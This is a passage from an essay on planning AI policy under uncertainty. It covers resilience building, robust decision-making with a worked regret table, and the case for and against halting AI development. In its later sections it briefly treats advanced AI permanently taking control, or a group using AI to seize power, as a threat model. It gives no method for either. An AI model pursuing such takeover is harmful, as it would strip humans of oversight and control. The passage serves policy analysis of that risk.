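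They explain why governments have done so little to build resilience. It requires legislation, money and cooperation between many agencies, and they think decades of accumulating vetoes and procedures have left the American government bad at providing all three. A president can restrict an AI company much more easily than he can repair thousands of hospital networks. This slowness is a practical objection to their own strategy, because defences that take ten years to build offer little protection if the AI arrives in two.

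### What can't wait for better AI

MacAskill and Moorhouse also prefer measures that waste little if they prove unnecessary, but they prepare for a much faster future. They consider the view that most preparation is pointless because a safe superintelligence could solve the remaining problems, and they accept it for some work. For example, if AI will soon speed up drug discovery, a chemist who searches for drugs by hand today adds little to what will be available after that.

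They think other work can't wait until then. Some problems may arise before AI is good enough to help with them, such as a small group trying to use AI to seize power. Some opportunities will close early, because governments are setting norms for autonomous weapons now and may agree new rules for outer space by about 2027. Also, civil servants who work on sensitive subjects often can't use the AI models the public uses, and it takes time to change the rules and train staff.

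Most of these preparations require few resources, as MacAskill and Moorhouse say, but not all of them are safe in every future. For example, they suggest speeding up algorithmic progress now, so that an intelligence explosion begins earlier and has less room to accelerate. If no explosion was otherwise going to happen soon, this would create the danger it was meant to reduce. A planner who wants measures that work in many futures should leave it out.

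### Choices that do tolerably in many futures

Lempert and Popper, analysts at the research organisation RAND, developed robust decision-making, a formal method for finding such measures. They began in the early 1990s, when one was working on climate change and the other on eastern Europe's move from communism to markets. Analysts use computers to test a proposed plan in a very large number of possible futures. They look for the conditions under which it fails, then change the plan and test it again. They want a plan that does reasonably well compared with the alternatives "no matter what future comes to pass".

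Analysts often compare plans by regret, which is how much worse a plan turns out than the best plan for that future. The following example extends the earlier one with a third future, in which early AI is catastrophic, and a third plan, a halt that costs 150 and prevents most of the damage:

| Plan | Late arrival | Early and manageable | Early and catastrophic | Largest regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|
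| Do nothing | 0 | 100 | 1,000 | 800 |
| Prepare | 10 | 40 | 700 | 500 |
| Halt | 150 | 150 | 200 | 150 |

If planners consider only the first two futures, preparing has the smallest regret. It is at most 10 worse than the best plan, compared with 60 for doing nothing and 150 for a halt. If they add the catastrophe, the halt has the smallest regret. Planners can use this method without probabilities, but they still have to decide which futures are plausible enough to include, and people with different views about AI will decide differently.

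Accepting that the course of AI is uncertain can still improve a plan. Using the Government Office for Science's scenarios, for instance, officials might find that a licensing system for frontier models works well in Augmented Growth but achieves little against the downloadable models of Open Frontier. They could then add better defences for hospitals without first agreeing on which scenario is likelier. *Tactical and Operational Exploratory Modeling for AI*, a proposal on LessWrong, suggests testing AI policies in thousands of computer-generated scenarios. This would uncover combinations nobody had thought of, but the results would still depend on the modellers' assumptions about how AI affects the world.

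The Technium offers a looser version of the same idea. Kelly advises people to judge a decision by whether it gives them more options later, and to treat goals as hypotheses they can discard. That advice suits a young person choosing what to study, but a ministry has to give up some options to build anything, so it needs a way to tell which ones are worth keeping.

### If one failure is enough

Hedging works best when people can survive a mistake and do better next time. If advanced AI could kill everyone or permanently take control, a plan that does tolerably in most futures but fails in one may not be good enough. In the table, preparation only reduces the harm of the catastrophe from 1,000 to 700. People who expect that catastrophe want a halt and consider better hospital software irrelevant.

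Some scholars make this argument, Winter and Bullock explain, by treating extinction as infinitely bad, so that even a tiny chance of it outweighs any finite benefit. Winter and Bullock reply that the potential benefits of AI may be just as large, since AI might prevent a nuclear war or a pandemic. With infinities on both sides, we can no longer use the calculation to decide what to do. They also doubt that restrictions in democracies would make a catastrophe less likely, because authoritarian states would carry on with the research. This objection doesn't apply to a halt that includes those states.

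If the losses are finite, the result depends on the probability of catastrophe. Suppose there is a 20% chance of the early, manageable future. Using the table's figures, a halt is better than preparation if the chance of the catastrophic future is above about 21%. If the catastrophe is ten times as bad, the threshold falls to about 2%. If there is also a one-in-five chance that other countries ignore the halt and make it useless, the threshold rises to about 3%. Serious people's estimates of the chance of catastrophe fall on both sides of each threshold. This disagreement matters far more than the one between 20% and 28%, because it changes what people should do.

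Drastic measures also do harm if the danger turns out to be overstated. Kapoor and Narayanan recall that the American government once restricted exports of encryption software and opened a criminal investigation into a programmer who had released some. Courts and officials later lifted the restrictions, and encryption became the basis of online banking and shopping. Winter and Bullock think the regulation of nuclear power has probably caused hundreds of thousands of deaths, because people went on breathing pollution that nuclear plants could have prevented. Kapoor and Narayanan argue that as AI models became cheaper to train, governments would need ever more control over what people may build and publish in order to enforce limits.

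Most of these harms are easier to reverse than extinction. The encryption rules ended, and countries can still build reactors. That is a good reason to accept more harm from too much caution than from too little, but not unlimited harm, since regulations tend to outlast their original purpose. Much of the work is also the same in either case. A government that wanted to enforce a halt would need the inspectors, tests and legal powers that Winter and Bullock want it to acquire anyway.

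Legislators could limit the harm from a mistaken halt by giving it an expiry date, so that it ends unless they vote to renew it. They would then have to decide what researchers must learn during the halt, because a halt that expires before anyone knows how to control the AI only postpones the failure.
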